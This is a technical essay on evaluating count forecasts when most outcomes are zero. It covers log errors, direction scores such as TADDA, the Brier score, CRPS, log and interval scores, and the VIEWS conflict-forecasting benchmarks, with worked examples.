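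One of the challenge's secondary scores groups deaths into bins that widen as the counts grow, somewhat like a log scale (0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and so on, up to a bin for more than 1,000). It uses the forecast probability of the bin that contains the outcome. Zero has its own bin, so the counts need no added constant. But the bin edges, like the constant, are a matter of judgement, and the score still adds a small amount to every bin to avoid infinite penalties.

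### The epidemic case on sparse data

Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on transformed scales, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 places. Scoring on the log scale increased the penalty for missing an upswing from low numbers and reduced the penalty for overshooting after a peak. Model rankings for individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but rankings by average score changed considerably. Their three reasons for using logarithms are weaker when most counts are zero.

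One reason to use log error is that it approximates percentage error, which users find easy to interpret across places of different sizes. As a rule of thumb, the approximation requires counts above 5 when the added constant is 1. In the example series, only the 4% of months with a count of 50 meet this condition. VIEWS reports a median of 28 deaths among non-zero country-months, so most of those meet it too. Most non-zero grid cells fall short because their median is between 1 and 3.

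They also argue that log error measures how well a forecast captured an epidemic's growth rate. If infections grow exponentially from a known starting count, the log error is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. But a count that starts at zero stays at zero under exponential growth at any rate, so an onset has no growth rate. Its size on the log scale depends on the added constant. A rise from 0 to 50 is 3.9 on the natural-log scale with a constant of 1 and 6.2 with a constant of 0.1.

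The remaining reason is that logarithms can give large and small places similar weight. This works when the standard deviation of the outcome is proportional to its mean, which was roughly true of the COVID-19 data. In sparse data, places also differ in how often anything happens, and logarithms leave the effect of that difference almost unchanged. Suppose one region has events in 20% of months and another in 1%, with the same mix of sizes as the example series. If the forecaster knows the best constant forecast for each region, the busier region's expected squared error is 19 times the quieter one's on raw counts and 17.5 times on the log scale.

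Bosse and colleagues warn that log-scale evaluation is unreliable when observed values are zero or very small, and they suggest adding a constant of 10 instead of 1 in such cases. The baseline model in their data often gave zero a substantial probability, and it scored worse on the log scale because a range that includes zero is very wide in relative terms. Every honest forecast for a series that is 80% zeros also gives zero a substantial probability.

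The argument about upswings is the strongest, because early warning mostly concerns rises from low levels. On raw counts, missing a rise from 0 to 50 deaths is no worse than missing one from 1,000 to 1,050, but on the log scale the first error is about 80 times as large. Anyone who uses the log scale for this reason should score full distributions, because a single-number forecast would still score best near zero.

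Researchers also disagree about what a reversed ranking means. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), Du shows that a smooth change of scale can reverse which of two forecasts the CRPS prefers, although the forecasts contain the same information on either scale. Du considers such a score questionable for supporting decisions. Bosse and colleagues accept the reversals and treat the scale as a choice about which errors matter, to be made with the people who use the forecasts. Their position is reasonable if those people can say whether they care about ratios or differences. If nobody has asked them, Du's objection stands, since the winner depends on a choice made for convenience. The logarithmic score avoids the problem because a change of scale leaves the difference between two forecasts' scores unchanged. It takes the logarithm of a probability rather than a count.

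### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Conflict researchers still use both logarithmic and raw scales. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* uses log(deaths + 1) "to conform with established practices". Mittermaier and colleagues use the new VIEWS scores, which are calculated on raw counts, and *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* uses logarithms only to colour its maps of deaths.

Outside conflict research, *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), a study of airline demand, reports absolute error and scores the forecast probabilities, including the probability of zero. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, an epidemiological study of COVID-19 in England, scores its projections on both the original and log scales, as Bosse and colleagues recommend.

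*Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a logarithmic mean absolute error for weekly counts from GDELT, a database of events reported in the news. It reports dense and sparse series separately and adds a measure of how well the forecasts capture large counts. On the sparse series, one neural network has the lowest average log error, which the paper attributes to the network's handling of long stretches of zeros. An all-zero forecast would also do well on this error wherever more than half the weeks are zero, so the score of that forecast is needed to tell how much the network learned beyond the zeros.

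## Sign accuracy and scores that reward the right direction

Absolute and log-scale errors both measure the distance between a forecast and a count. Users of conflict forecasts often care more about whether violence in a place is about to rise or fall. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* explains that the first VIEWS competition focused on changes for this reason. Existing systems were good at predicting that a conflict would continue, but they still failed to anticipate sudden escalations and lulls.

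The simplest measure of direction is sign accuracy, the share of months in which the forecast change has the same sign as the actual change. Both changes start from the latest observed count, $y_T$, so a month counts as correct if

$$\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_{T+h} - y_T) = \operatorname{sign}(y_{T+h} - y_T) .$$

The sign is positive for a rise, negative for a fall and zero for no change. In a sparse series most months have the same count as the month before, so sign accuracy depends heavily on how the analyst treats those months.

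### Three ways to treat an unchanged month

Analysts can treat no change as a third outcome, alongside a rise and a fall. A forecast then gets an unchanged month right only by predicting no change. They can instead multiply the forecast change by the actual change and count the month as correct if the product is positive. Every unchanged month is then an error, because the product is zero whatever the forecast was. They can also leave unchanged months out. The table gives the long-run results for one-month-ahead forecasts of the independent example series.

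| Forecast | No change is a third outcome | No change is an error | Unchanged months left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 65.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All-zero | 81.2% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Always 0.5 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 96.4% |
| True mean (2.4) | 26.2% | 26.2% | 76.1% |

The last-value forecast always predicts no change, so it is right only when two consecutive months have the same count. The months are independent, so the chance of this is $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.04^2$, or 65.5%. The true mean predicts a rise after a 0 or a 1 and a fall after a 5 or a 50. It never predicts no change, so it can be right only in the 34.5% of months in which the count changes. It gets 76.1% of those right, which is 26.2% of all months. The last value therefore scores 39 percentage points higher than the true mean if no change counts as a third outcome, but 76 points lower if the analyst leaves out unchanged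 months.

The all-zero forecast scores even higher than the last value in the first column. It predicts no change after an empty month and a fall after any other month. In the independent version these are always the most likely outcomes, so no forecast can have a higher sign accuracy. The all-zero forecast gets every fall right and misses every rise, and since rises and falls are equally common in the long run, it gets half of the changes right.

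Leaving out unchanged months creates the opposite incentive. After an empty month, the count can only stay at zero or rise. Once the analyst drops the months in which it stays at zero, every remaining month that follows an empty one is an onset, and any positive forecast has the right direction. This is why a constant forecast of 0.5 reaches 96.4% without using any data. A forecast of 0.001 after every empty month would catch just as many onsets but be useless as a warning.

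Rounding can also change the result. After a month with a count of zero, a forecast of 0.4 predicts a rise, but once rounded to 0 it predicts no change.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had to deal with a similar problem in the 1880s. Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. There were 2,803 of them:

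| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times (96.6%). Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%).

This happens for the same reason that the median of a sparse series is zero. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts were correct, so a typical one had less than an even chance of being right, and replacing it with a forecast of no tornado would have raised the expected number of correct forecasts. Withdrawing half of the tornado forecasts at random would have raised accuracy to about 97.4% but lost about 14 correct warnings.

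Other writers responded within months with different measures. G. K. Gilbert's ratio, which meteorologists now call the critical success index, leaves out correct forecasts of no tornado. It divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 28/123, or 23%, and gives 0 to anyone who never forecasts a tornado. Leaving out correct "no" forecasts is also practical because, as Glahn (2005) points out, nobody knows how many of them modern tornado warnings imply. The correct zeros in a conflict grid can be counted, but their number depends on how much desert the grid includes.

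Peirce's score takes the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracts the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley raised a false alarm:

$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} \approx 0.52 .$$

Heidke's score measures improvement over chance. Iowa State University's *Verification Metrics* defines it as the number of correct forecasts minus the number expected by chance, divided by the total number of forecasts minus the number expected to be correct by chance. Random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would have been right about 2,656 times, so Finley's Heidke score is 36%. Both scores are 0 for a forecaster who gives the same answer every time.

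CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, also calculates an odds ratio of about 45. This means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high when Finley forecast one as when he did not. The example instead interprets the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, which can't be right because Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms.

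These measures also create incentives. When tornadoes are rare, a false alarm barely lowers Peirce's score, so the score is close to the share of tornadoes that were forecast. Finley could have raised his expected score by forecasting a tornado whenever the chance exceeded 1.8%, the overall share of cases with a tornado. Under plain accuracy, the threshold would be 50%. Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding how likely an event must be before a warning is worthwhile, and someone who has to act on the warnings is better placed to decide that.

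Correcting direction scores for chance doesn't remove the all-zero forecast's advantage. In the independent example series, with no change counted as a third outcome, the all-zero forecast has a Heidke score of 57%, compared with 11% for the true mean and 0 for the last value. The all-zero forecast still scores well after the correction because the direction it predicts depends on the last count. After a count of 50 it predicts a fall, which is usually correct, and after a zero it predicts no change. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of meteorologists, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. For sparse counts, the all-zero forecast should be one of the references, because otherwise a model can appear skilful just by predicting that violence will stop.

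### A score for size and direction together

The organisers of the first VIEWS competition designed a score called targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation (TADDA). It adds a penalty for the wrong direction to an ordinary absolute error. The competition's target was the change in log deaths, with 1 added to each count. For a forecast change $\hat{\Delta}$ and an actual change $\Delta$, the score is

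$$\text{TADDA} = |\hat{\Delta} - \Delta| + a, \qquad a = \begin{cases} |\hat{\Delta}| - \varepsilon & \text{if one change is above } \varepsilon \text{ and the other below } -\varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The organisers chose a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.048$, which corresponds to a change in deaths of about 5%. A change of a single death stays within this tolerance only when counts are around 20 or more. A rise from 0 to 1 death is a log change of 0.69, far above it.

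Suppose the latest count is 1, the forecast is 0 and the actual count is 5. The forecast change is −0.69 and the actual change is 1.10, so the absolute error is 1.79. The penalty for the wrong direction is $0.69 - 0.048 \approx 0.65$, and the total is 2.44. A no-change forecast would have scored 1.10.

A no-change forecast never predicts a direction, but it never receives TADDA's penalty, because a forecast change of zero is always within the tolerance.

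The penalty has no effect on onsets either. Deaths can't fall below zero, so after a month with no deaths, neither the forecast change nor the actual change can be negative. The two therefore can't have opposite signs, and TADDA equals the absolute log error. The forecast with the lowest expected score is then no change, unless the chance of an onset is above one half.

The table gives expected TADDA for one-month-ahead forecasts of the example series.

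| Forecast | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Last value (no change) | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| All-zero | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| True mean given the latest month | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| True median given the latest month | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Lower is better, so the true mean comes last in both versions. Yet in months when the count changes, it has the right direction 76% of the time in the independent version and 69% in the clustered one, while the last value never does.

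In the competition, no country-level entry beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. Two grid-level entries did so for some months of the live forecasting period, but none did in the test years, 2017 to 2019. The independent scoring committee judged accuracy by mean squared error alone, objecting that TADDA would favour a model that predicted close to no change everywhere.

### Why cautious forecasts win

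Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explain the result in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* by deriving the optimal point forecast for TADDA. Let $\pi_+$ be the forecaster's probability of a rise larger than the tolerance, and $\pi_-$ the probability of a fall larger than the tolerance.

If neither probability exceeds one half, the median change is within the tolerance. The median minimises the absolute error and can't receive a penalty, so it is the best forecast. On a sparse series, the median is nearly always zero.

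Now suppose $\pi_+$ exceeds one half, so that the median change is above $\varepsilon$. Any forecast below $\varepsilon$ is a poor choice, because raising it to $\varepsilon$ lowers the expected absolute error without adding a penalty. Above $\varepsilon$, the forecast receives a penalty of $\hat{\Delta} - \varepsilon$ whenever deaths fall, which happens with probability $\pi_-$. The expected penalty is the same as the absolute error would be if the distribution had an extra weight of $\pi_-$ placed exactly at $\varepsilon$. The best forecast is therefore the median of this enlarged distribution, which the extra weight pulls towards $\varepsilon$:

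$$\hat{\Delta}^* = \begin{cases} \text{the median change} & \text{if } \pi_+ \le \tfrac12 \text{ and } \pi_- \le \tfrac12, \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \pi_+ \le \tfrac12(1 + \pi_-), \\ \text{the } \tfrac12(1 - \pi_-) \text{ quantile} & \text{if } \pi_+ > \tfrac12(1 + \pi_-). \end{cases}$$

The same rule applies to falls, with the signs reversed. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance of a rise and a 30% chance of a fall should predict a change of 0.048, or about 5%, even if the likely rise is tenfold. A larger forecast is worth the risk only if the probability of a rise exceeds 65%, and the forecaster should then report the 35th percentile instead of the median.

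This caution is more common with sparse data but can also occur without them. In one example, changes follow a smooth, skewed distribution that the forecaster knows exactly, with a 62% chance of a rise beyond the tolerance. The mean change is 0.167 and the median is 0.120, but the best forecast under TADDA is about 0.06. Forecasting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.216 for predicting no change.

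Bracher and colleagues then tested whether a forecast designed for TADDA could beat a forecast of no change on the competition's data. Their model takes a country's last nine monthly death counts and treats each as equally likely to recur. From this distribution they calculated two forecasts of log change: the mean, which suits squared error, and the best forecast for TADDA. The table gives average scores for African countries from 2017 to 2019, at two to seven months ahead. The VIEWS ensemble combines the competition entries, with weights based on their squared errors.

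| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine-month model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month model, tailored to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The ensemble has the lowest squared error and the highest TADDA. The tailored forecasts beat the no-change forecast at every horizon, but only by 3% on average. At seven months the scores are almost equal, at 0.388 and 0.389.

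The observed log change was exactly zero in 72.0% of cases, which makes a no-change forecast hard to beat on any measure of this kind. The tailored forecasts were zero more often, in 78.8% of cases, while the means were zero in 63.9%. The tailored version thus beat the no-change forecast by matching it in most cases and predicting a change only when the recent record pointed strongly in one direction.

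With windows of three to seven months, even the means did slightly better than the no-change forecast under TADDA, so the scoring committee overstated its case when it wrote that no model could do so. The competition's result is weak evidence that changes in violence are unpredictable, because most entrants optimised for squared error, which the organisers had announced as the main measure, and on that measure the ensemble's error was 30% lower than that of the no-change forecast.

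*The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) proposes that future models could be trained directly on measures such as TADDA to match what policymakers and aid groups need. On sparse data, training on TADDA itself would work against that aim, because the model would learn to predict no change after almost every quiet month.

### Two variants of the score

During the competition, the organisers added a second version of TADDA that treats no change as a separate direction, and they later judged that it would have suited their purpose better. This version penalises a no-change forecast when deaths rise, but only by the size of the tolerance.

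Suppose the latest month's count was 0. If the forecast is 0 and the next count is 50, the original score is 3.93 and the new one is 3.98. If the forecast is 50 and the next count is 0, the original score is still 3.93, but the new one is 7.82. The revision raises the penalty for the missed onset by about 1% and nearly doubles the penalty for the false alarm, so forecasters have even more reason to predict no change on sparse series. Bracher and colleagues derive that a forecaster should predict a rise larger than the tolerance only when the probability of such a rise exceeds two thirds.

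Another variant squares both the distance and the penalty. Its best forecast is the mean log change if that is within the tolerance. If the mean $\mu$ is above the tolerance, the best forecast is

$$\frac{\mu + \pi_- \, \varepsilon}{1 + \pi_-} ,$$

which is a little closer to $\varepsilon$ than the mean is. After an empty month $\pi_-$ is zero, so the best forecast is the same as under squared log error, and an honest forecaster no longer has to report zero. A few more entries beat the no-change forecast when the organisers used squared distances. But the penalty still does nothing for onsets.

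### Scoring the probability of a rise

Instead of combining size and direction in one number, Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring size with an ordinary error measure and direction with the Brier score. The Brier score needs a probability, $p$, that the count will rise. If $o$ is 1 when it rises and 0 when it does not, the score for one month is $(p - o)^2$, and lower is better. When the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

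$$\mathbb{E}\,(p - o)^2 = q(1 - q) + (p - q)^2 .$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when $p = q$. A forecast of 0% is therefore best only if a rise is impossible. Under sign accuracy, "no change" can be the best forecast even when the chance of a rise is 40%.

A last-value forecast doesn't include a probability, but predicting no change amounts to giving a rise a 0% chance. In the clustered example series, the true chance of a rise is 5% after a month with a count of 0, 40% after a count of 1, 16% after a count of 5 and 0% after a count of 50. The table compares three forecasters, one of which always gives 9%, the long-run share of months with a rise.

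| Forecast chance of a rise | After an empty month | After a non-zero month | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.050 | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| Always 9% | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.082 |
| True probability | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.070 |

Over all months, forecasting the true probabilities gives a score 22% lower than always forecasting 0%. About 90% of that gain comes from months that follow a non-zero month. After an empty month, the score is only 5% lower. In general, forecasting the true probability $q$ instead of 0 lowers the expected score from $q$ to $q(1 - q)$, a reduction by the fraction $q$. If the chance of an onset is 1%, forecasting 1% therefore scores only 1% better on average than forecasting 0%.

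The overall Brier score can therefore hide a model's failure to anticipate onsets. A model that uses the true probabilities after non-zero months but always forecasts 0% after empty ones scores 0.072, against 0.070 for the perfect forecaster. Reporting scores separately for the two groups of months reveals the problem, because after empty months this model does no better than the last-value forecast. Even then, a short test may contain too few onsets to distinguish a forecast of 5% from one of 0%.

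The groups should depend on the latest observed count, which the forecaster already knows, and not on the outcome. Within such groups, the true probability still has the best expected score. The evaluation of the first VIEWS competition included separate squared errors for cases in which deaths rose, fell or stayed about the same. This breakdown helps show where a model goes wrong, but it is a bad basis for choosing a model, because nobody knows in advance which group a month will belong to. In the independent example series, the average count in months with a rise is 13.2. A forecaster who always predicted 13 would do better in that group than one who predicted the true mean of 2.4, but would be far too high in most other months. Leaving unchanged months out of sign accuracy has the same flaw, because it also selects months by their outcome.

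### Threshold questions about conflict counts

Some tests avoid the problem of ties by asking whether a count will exceed a threshold. ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions for AI systems, builds questions of this kind from ACLED's conflict data. Kevin Murphy (2026) reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that only 5 of 40 such ForecastBench questions from two dates in the autumn of 2025 resolved "yes".

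Half of the questions ask about any increase. For example, one asks whether Sri Lanka will have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. Five of the questions in this half (25%) resolved "yes". The other half ask about a tenfold spike, and none resolved "yes".

The comparison with an average helps explain why "no" is so common even in the first half. A few large months raise the average of a volatile series above most of its values. In the independent example series, only 10% of months exceed the true mean of 2.4, although the risk never changes. A "no" here means that the coming month was below average, as most months in such a series are. It doesn't imply that violence fell.

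The spike questions need a further adjustment because ten times zero is zero, so a single death after a year without any would count as a tenfold increase. ForecastBench therefore adds one to the average before multiplying. Its question about Finland asks whether deaths will exceed ten times "one plus" the 30-day average, so a country with a year of zeros needs at least 11 deaths for a "yes". After an empty year in the independent example series, the chance of a "yes" next month is 4% with the added one and would be 20% without it. In the clustered version, the figures are 1% and 5%. As with log errors, the added constant determines how much small counts matter, and here it restricts a "yes" to large onsets.

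Always answering "no" with certainty gives a Brier score of 0.125 on the 40 questions. Murphy calls this a strong baseline, but forecasting the past rate of "yes" for each question type scores 0.094 and also needs no knowledge of any country. In ForecastBench's earlier data, 23% of the questions about any increase resolved "yes" and none of the spike questions did. A system that scores 0.10 would beat the constant "no" but do worse than a forecast based only on these rates. Murphy's own baseline for these questions uses the rates for each type, which is the right standard.

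The 5 in 40 also depends on which resolution date is used. Each question has several, and the Sri Lanka question resolved "no" after one week and one month but "yes" after three months. Murphy lists no "yes" answers for the November batch that includes it, so the figure seems to use one date per question. Some dates are also much easier to forecast than others. For the one-week version, about 23 of the 30 days had already passed when the forecast was due, so anyone with up-to-date event data could have counted the events for most of the period.

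The spike questions provide little evidence on whether a forecaster should answer 0% or something slightly higher. Murphy's forecasting system, a language model with web search, limits each submitted probability to between 2% and 98%. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 0% if the question resolves "no" and about 0.04 better if it resolves "yes", so it has the better expected score whenever the true chance of a "yes" is above 1%. None of the twenty spike questions resolved "yes", but twenty questions are too few to tell whether the chance is above 1%. Even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 14%.

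## Scoring probability forecasts when most outcomes are zero

The answer to a threshold question is a single probability. Answering the question for every threshold (more than 0 deaths, more than 1, more than 2 and so on) gives a full probability distribution for the count. Suppose a region has a 98% chance of no deaths next month and a 2% chance of 300. The full distribution shows the small chance of a catastrophe, but the mean (6) and the median (0) do not.

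Teams in the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge submitted each distribution as a list of samples. Hegre and colleagues accepted between 15 and 1,000 samples for each place and month. With 1,000 samples, the forecast above can be written as 980 zeros and 20 values of 300. With 15 samples, a single 300 represents a 6.7% chance, so the forecaster has to exaggerate the risk or leave it out.

The challenge scored forecasts with the CRPS, a version of the log score, and the interval score. Lower is better for all three. In their standard forms they are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The three scores differ greatly in how they treat a confident forecast of zero.

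### CRPS

Let $F(k)$ be the forecast probability that the count is at most $k$. For counts, the CRPS is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left( F(k) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le k\} \right)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y \le k\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each term is the Brier score for one threshold question, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds.

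Take a forecaster who reports the true probabilities of the independent example series. The chance of a count above 0 is 20%, the chance of a count above 1, 2, 3 or 4 is 10%, and the chance of a count above any threshold from 5 to 49 is 4%. If the month turns out empty, the score is

$$0.2^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 + 45 \times 0.04^2 = 0.152 .$$

For an all-zero forecast, every $F(k)$ is 1. The sum then includes a 1 for each threshold below the observed count, so it equals that count, which is also the absolute error.

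| Outcome | Share of months | CRPS, all-zero | CRPS, true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6% | 5 | 3.95 |
| 50 | 4% | 50 | 45.35 |
| Expected score | | 2.40 | 2.25 |

The true distribution scores only 6% better. Even in a month with a count of 50, it improves the score by less than a tenth, because it gave that count only a 4% chance.

The expected advantage of the true distribution over all-zero has a simple form:

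$$\sum_k \left(1 - F(k)\right) - \sum_k F(k)\left(1 - F(k)\right) = \sum_k \left(1 - F(k)\right)^2 .$$

The percentage gain therefore cannot exceed the chance of a non-zero count. In a grid cell with a 1% chance of deaths, a perfect forecast lowers the expected CRPS by at most 1%, however many people might die. In the clustered version of the example series, knowing the true probabilities lowers the CRPS by 21% over all months (from 2.40 to 1.91), but by only 1.6% after a month with a zero count, when a warning of an onset would be most useful.

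Hegre and colleagues illustrate the CRPS with an example in which a confident forecast of zero scores worse than it usually would. The confident forecast gives 90% to 0 deaths and 10% to 101, and the cautious one gives 50% to 0 and 50% to 120. In a month with no deaths and a month with 101, the confident forecast scores 1.01 and 81.81, while the cautious one scores 30 both times and so has the better average. But half of the months in this example are violent, and the article acknowledges that real data have far more zeros. If fewer than about 36% of months had 101 deaths and the rest had none, the confident forecast would have the better average.

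### The log score

The log score depends only on the probability $f(y)$ that the forecast gave to the count that occurred:

$$\text{log score} = -\log_2 f(y) .$$

In the independent example series, the true distribution scores $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ in an empty month and $-\log_2 0.04 \approx 4.64$ in a month with a count of 50. Its expected score is 1.02. The all-zero forecast scores a perfect 0 in every empty month and infinity in every other month, so one event in the test makes its average infinite.

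The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that was certain of zero deaths, whether one person dies or 5,000 do. It is therefore a strict test of whether the forecaster left some chance of an event, but it doesn't measure how far off the forecast was.

The infinite penalty also hits sensible forecasts. A list of 1,000 samples might include 49 and 51 but not 50, and it would then give a count of 50 a probability of zero. The binned version that VIEWS uses avoids this by adding one extra sample to each of its 11 bins. If $n_b$ of the 1,000 samples fall in the bin that contains the outcome, the score is

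$$-\log_2 \frac{n_b + 1}{1011} .$$

An all-zero forecast now scores 0.014 in an empty month and 9.98 in any other month. Keeping the penalty finite makes the score improper. In their preprint, Hegre and colleagues attribute this to the binning and note that a forecaster could gain by moving a few samples towards the most likely bin. Their journal article states more precisely that, without the extra samples, the score would still be proper for the bin probabilities.

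The distortion is tiny for most forecasts. In the example series, the best submission has about 802 zeros instead of 800. The distortion matters more where events are very rare. Changing one of 1,000 zeros to a non-zero count improves the score by 1 if the outcome falls in that count's bin, because $n_b + 1$ doubles from 1 to 2. The same change worsens the score by 0.00144 in a month without deaths. A list of 1,000 zeros is therefore the best entry for any cell where the chance of deaths is below about 0.14% a month, or one month in 700. Most desert cells are probably below that level.

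### The interval score

The interval score judges a range. VIEWS uses the central 90% interval, which runs from the forecast's 5% quantile, $L$, to its 95% quantile, $U$. The score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it:

$$\text{IS} = (U - L) + 20 \max(L - y, 0) + 20 \max(y - U, 0) .$$

The multiplier is $2/0.1 = 20$, where 0.1 is the probability left outside the interval. For the true distribution of the independent example series, the interval is 0 to 5. Any count up to 5 scores 5, a count of 50 scores $5 + 20 \times 45 = 905$, and the expected score is 41. The all-zero interval has no width, so it scores 20 times the count, or 48 on average. An all-zero forecast's interval score is always 20 times its CRPS, so reporting both adds no evidence about that forecast.

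A valid 90% interval can also contain only zero. In the clustered version, 95% of the months that follow an empty month are also empty, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. It covers the outcome 95% of the time, more than the required 90%, but misses every event. The all-zero forecast has the same interval, so it gets the same score as a forecaster who knows that the chance of a count of 50 is 1%. The interval score can't distinguish these forecasts wherever the chance of an event is 5% or less, which is true of nearly all grid cells.

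The same problem affects coverage. An interval of 0 to 0 for every grid cell would cover about 99% of cell-months but none of those with deaths. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) addresses this with a variant of conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to build intervals with a guaranteed rate of coverage. The standard guarantee holds only on average over all outcomes. The variant guarantees the rate within each user-chosen range of death counts, so good coverage of zeros can't offset poor coverage of high counts. In tests on simulated data and conflict deaths, coverage became more even and the intervals slightly wider. Some widening is unavoidable because intervals in quiet places must reach above zero to cover onsets.

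### When the scores disagree

The table adds a third forecast for the independent example series, a Poisson distribution with the correct mean of 2.4.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 2.40 | infinite | 2.01 | 48 |
| Poisson with mean 2.4 | 3.29 | 9.41 | 3.36 | 41 |
| True distribution | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 41 |

The Poisson forecast is poor. It gives an empty month a 9% chance, compared with a true chance of 80%, and gives a count of 50 practically no chance. Its CRPS is 37% worse than that of the all-zero forecast. The ordinary log score ranks it above all-zero because any positive probability scores better than none, but the binned version reverses that order by limiting the penalty for an event forecast as impossible to 9.98. The Poisson forecast and the true distribution get the same interval score because both have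 a 90% interval of 0 to 5.

The scores also differ in how quickly they show that the all-zero forecast is worse than the true distribution. In the independent version, all-zero has a better CRPS than the true distribution in 43% of one-year tests, and a better interval score in 24%. It has a better log score, binned or not, only when all twelve months have zero counts, which happens 7% of the time. With few series and a short test, the log score is better for detecting spurious zeros, and the CRPS is then useful for judging the size of the errors.

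Real demand data show the same disagreement. In *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010) fitted models to 45 months of demand for 1,046 car parts and tested them on the next six months. For forecasts one month ahead, the all-zero forecast had the lowest scaled absolute error of any method, about half that of a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean. On the ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for counts, the all-zero forecast was about 10% better than the fixed-mean Poisson, while a negative binomial distribution with a mean that could change over time was about 24% better than that Poisson. The negative binomial also allows more variation than a Poisson. The all-zero forecast's log score was infinitely bad.

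Snyder and colleagues point out that anyone who relied on absolute error would hold no safety stock of any part. Their test also somewhat favored the real models because it included only parts with demand in at least ten months. They expected that adding sparser parts would shift both absolute error and the ranked probability score in favor of the all-zero forecast. When they instead scored forecasts of the total over the six test months, the all-zero forecast's ranked probability score was about 3% worse than the fixed Poisson's.

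### The VIEWS benchmarks for countries

The 2023/24 challenge compared entries with several simple distributions, which the organisers also scored on each year from 2018 to 2023. The first is the all-zero forecast, and the second is a Poisson distribution centred on the previous October's count. The third, which the organisers call "conflictology", treats the country's twelve monthly counts up to that October as equally likely outcomes, so the forecast for every month of 2018 used the counts from November 2016 to October 2017. The fourth draws from the pooled counts of all countries over the past 240 months, so a country at war and a country at peace get practically the same forecast.

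The preprint and the journal article give the same scores. Except for the column for 2023, the table shows averages over the six years.

| Country benchmark | CRPS | CRPS in 2023 | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 56.8 | 53.5 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Last value | 158.2 | 679.0 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
| Country's past 12 months | 49.4 | 50.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| All countries' past 240 months | 56.2 | 52.7 | 1.14 | 1,101 |

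The forecast based on the country's past twelve months is the best of the four on every average. It beats the all-zero forecast by 13% on the CRPS and 59% on the binned log score. Most of the difference in log score comes from assigning some probability to deaths in countries with recent violence, which improves the CRPS only slightly.

Hegre and colleagues write that the pooled benchmark does "considerably better" than the all-zero forecast. This is true of its log score, which is 28% better, but its CRPS is only 1% better. The pooled forecast should be well calibrated on average, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time across all countries. But it doesn't distinguish countries by risk, so good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecast is useful.

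The last-value benchmark has a much worse CRPS than the all-zero benchmark but a better log score. It usually assigns some probability to deaths in countries where a war is continuing, and the binned log score limits the penalty when its numbers are far off.

Two statements in the article conflict with its own table. The article says the last-value benchmark did worse than all-zero from 2021 to 2023, but the benchmark's CRPS was slightly better in 2021, at 85.6 against 87.3. It also says deaths fell in 2022, but the all-zero forecast's CRPS, which equals the average number of deaths per country-month, rose from 87 in 2021 to 121 in 2022. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also reported that more people died in state-based conflicts in 2022 than in any year since 1994.

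### The count behind the 2023 score

Most of the last-value benchmark's CRPS of 679 in 2023 comes from one count, recorded in October 2022, which the benchmark repeats as its forecast for all twelve months of 2023. Hegre and colleagues do not identify this count, but its size can be worked out from the mean squared error (1,134,237) and mean absolute error (9.78) that Mittermaier and colleagues report for the same benchmark at the grid level.

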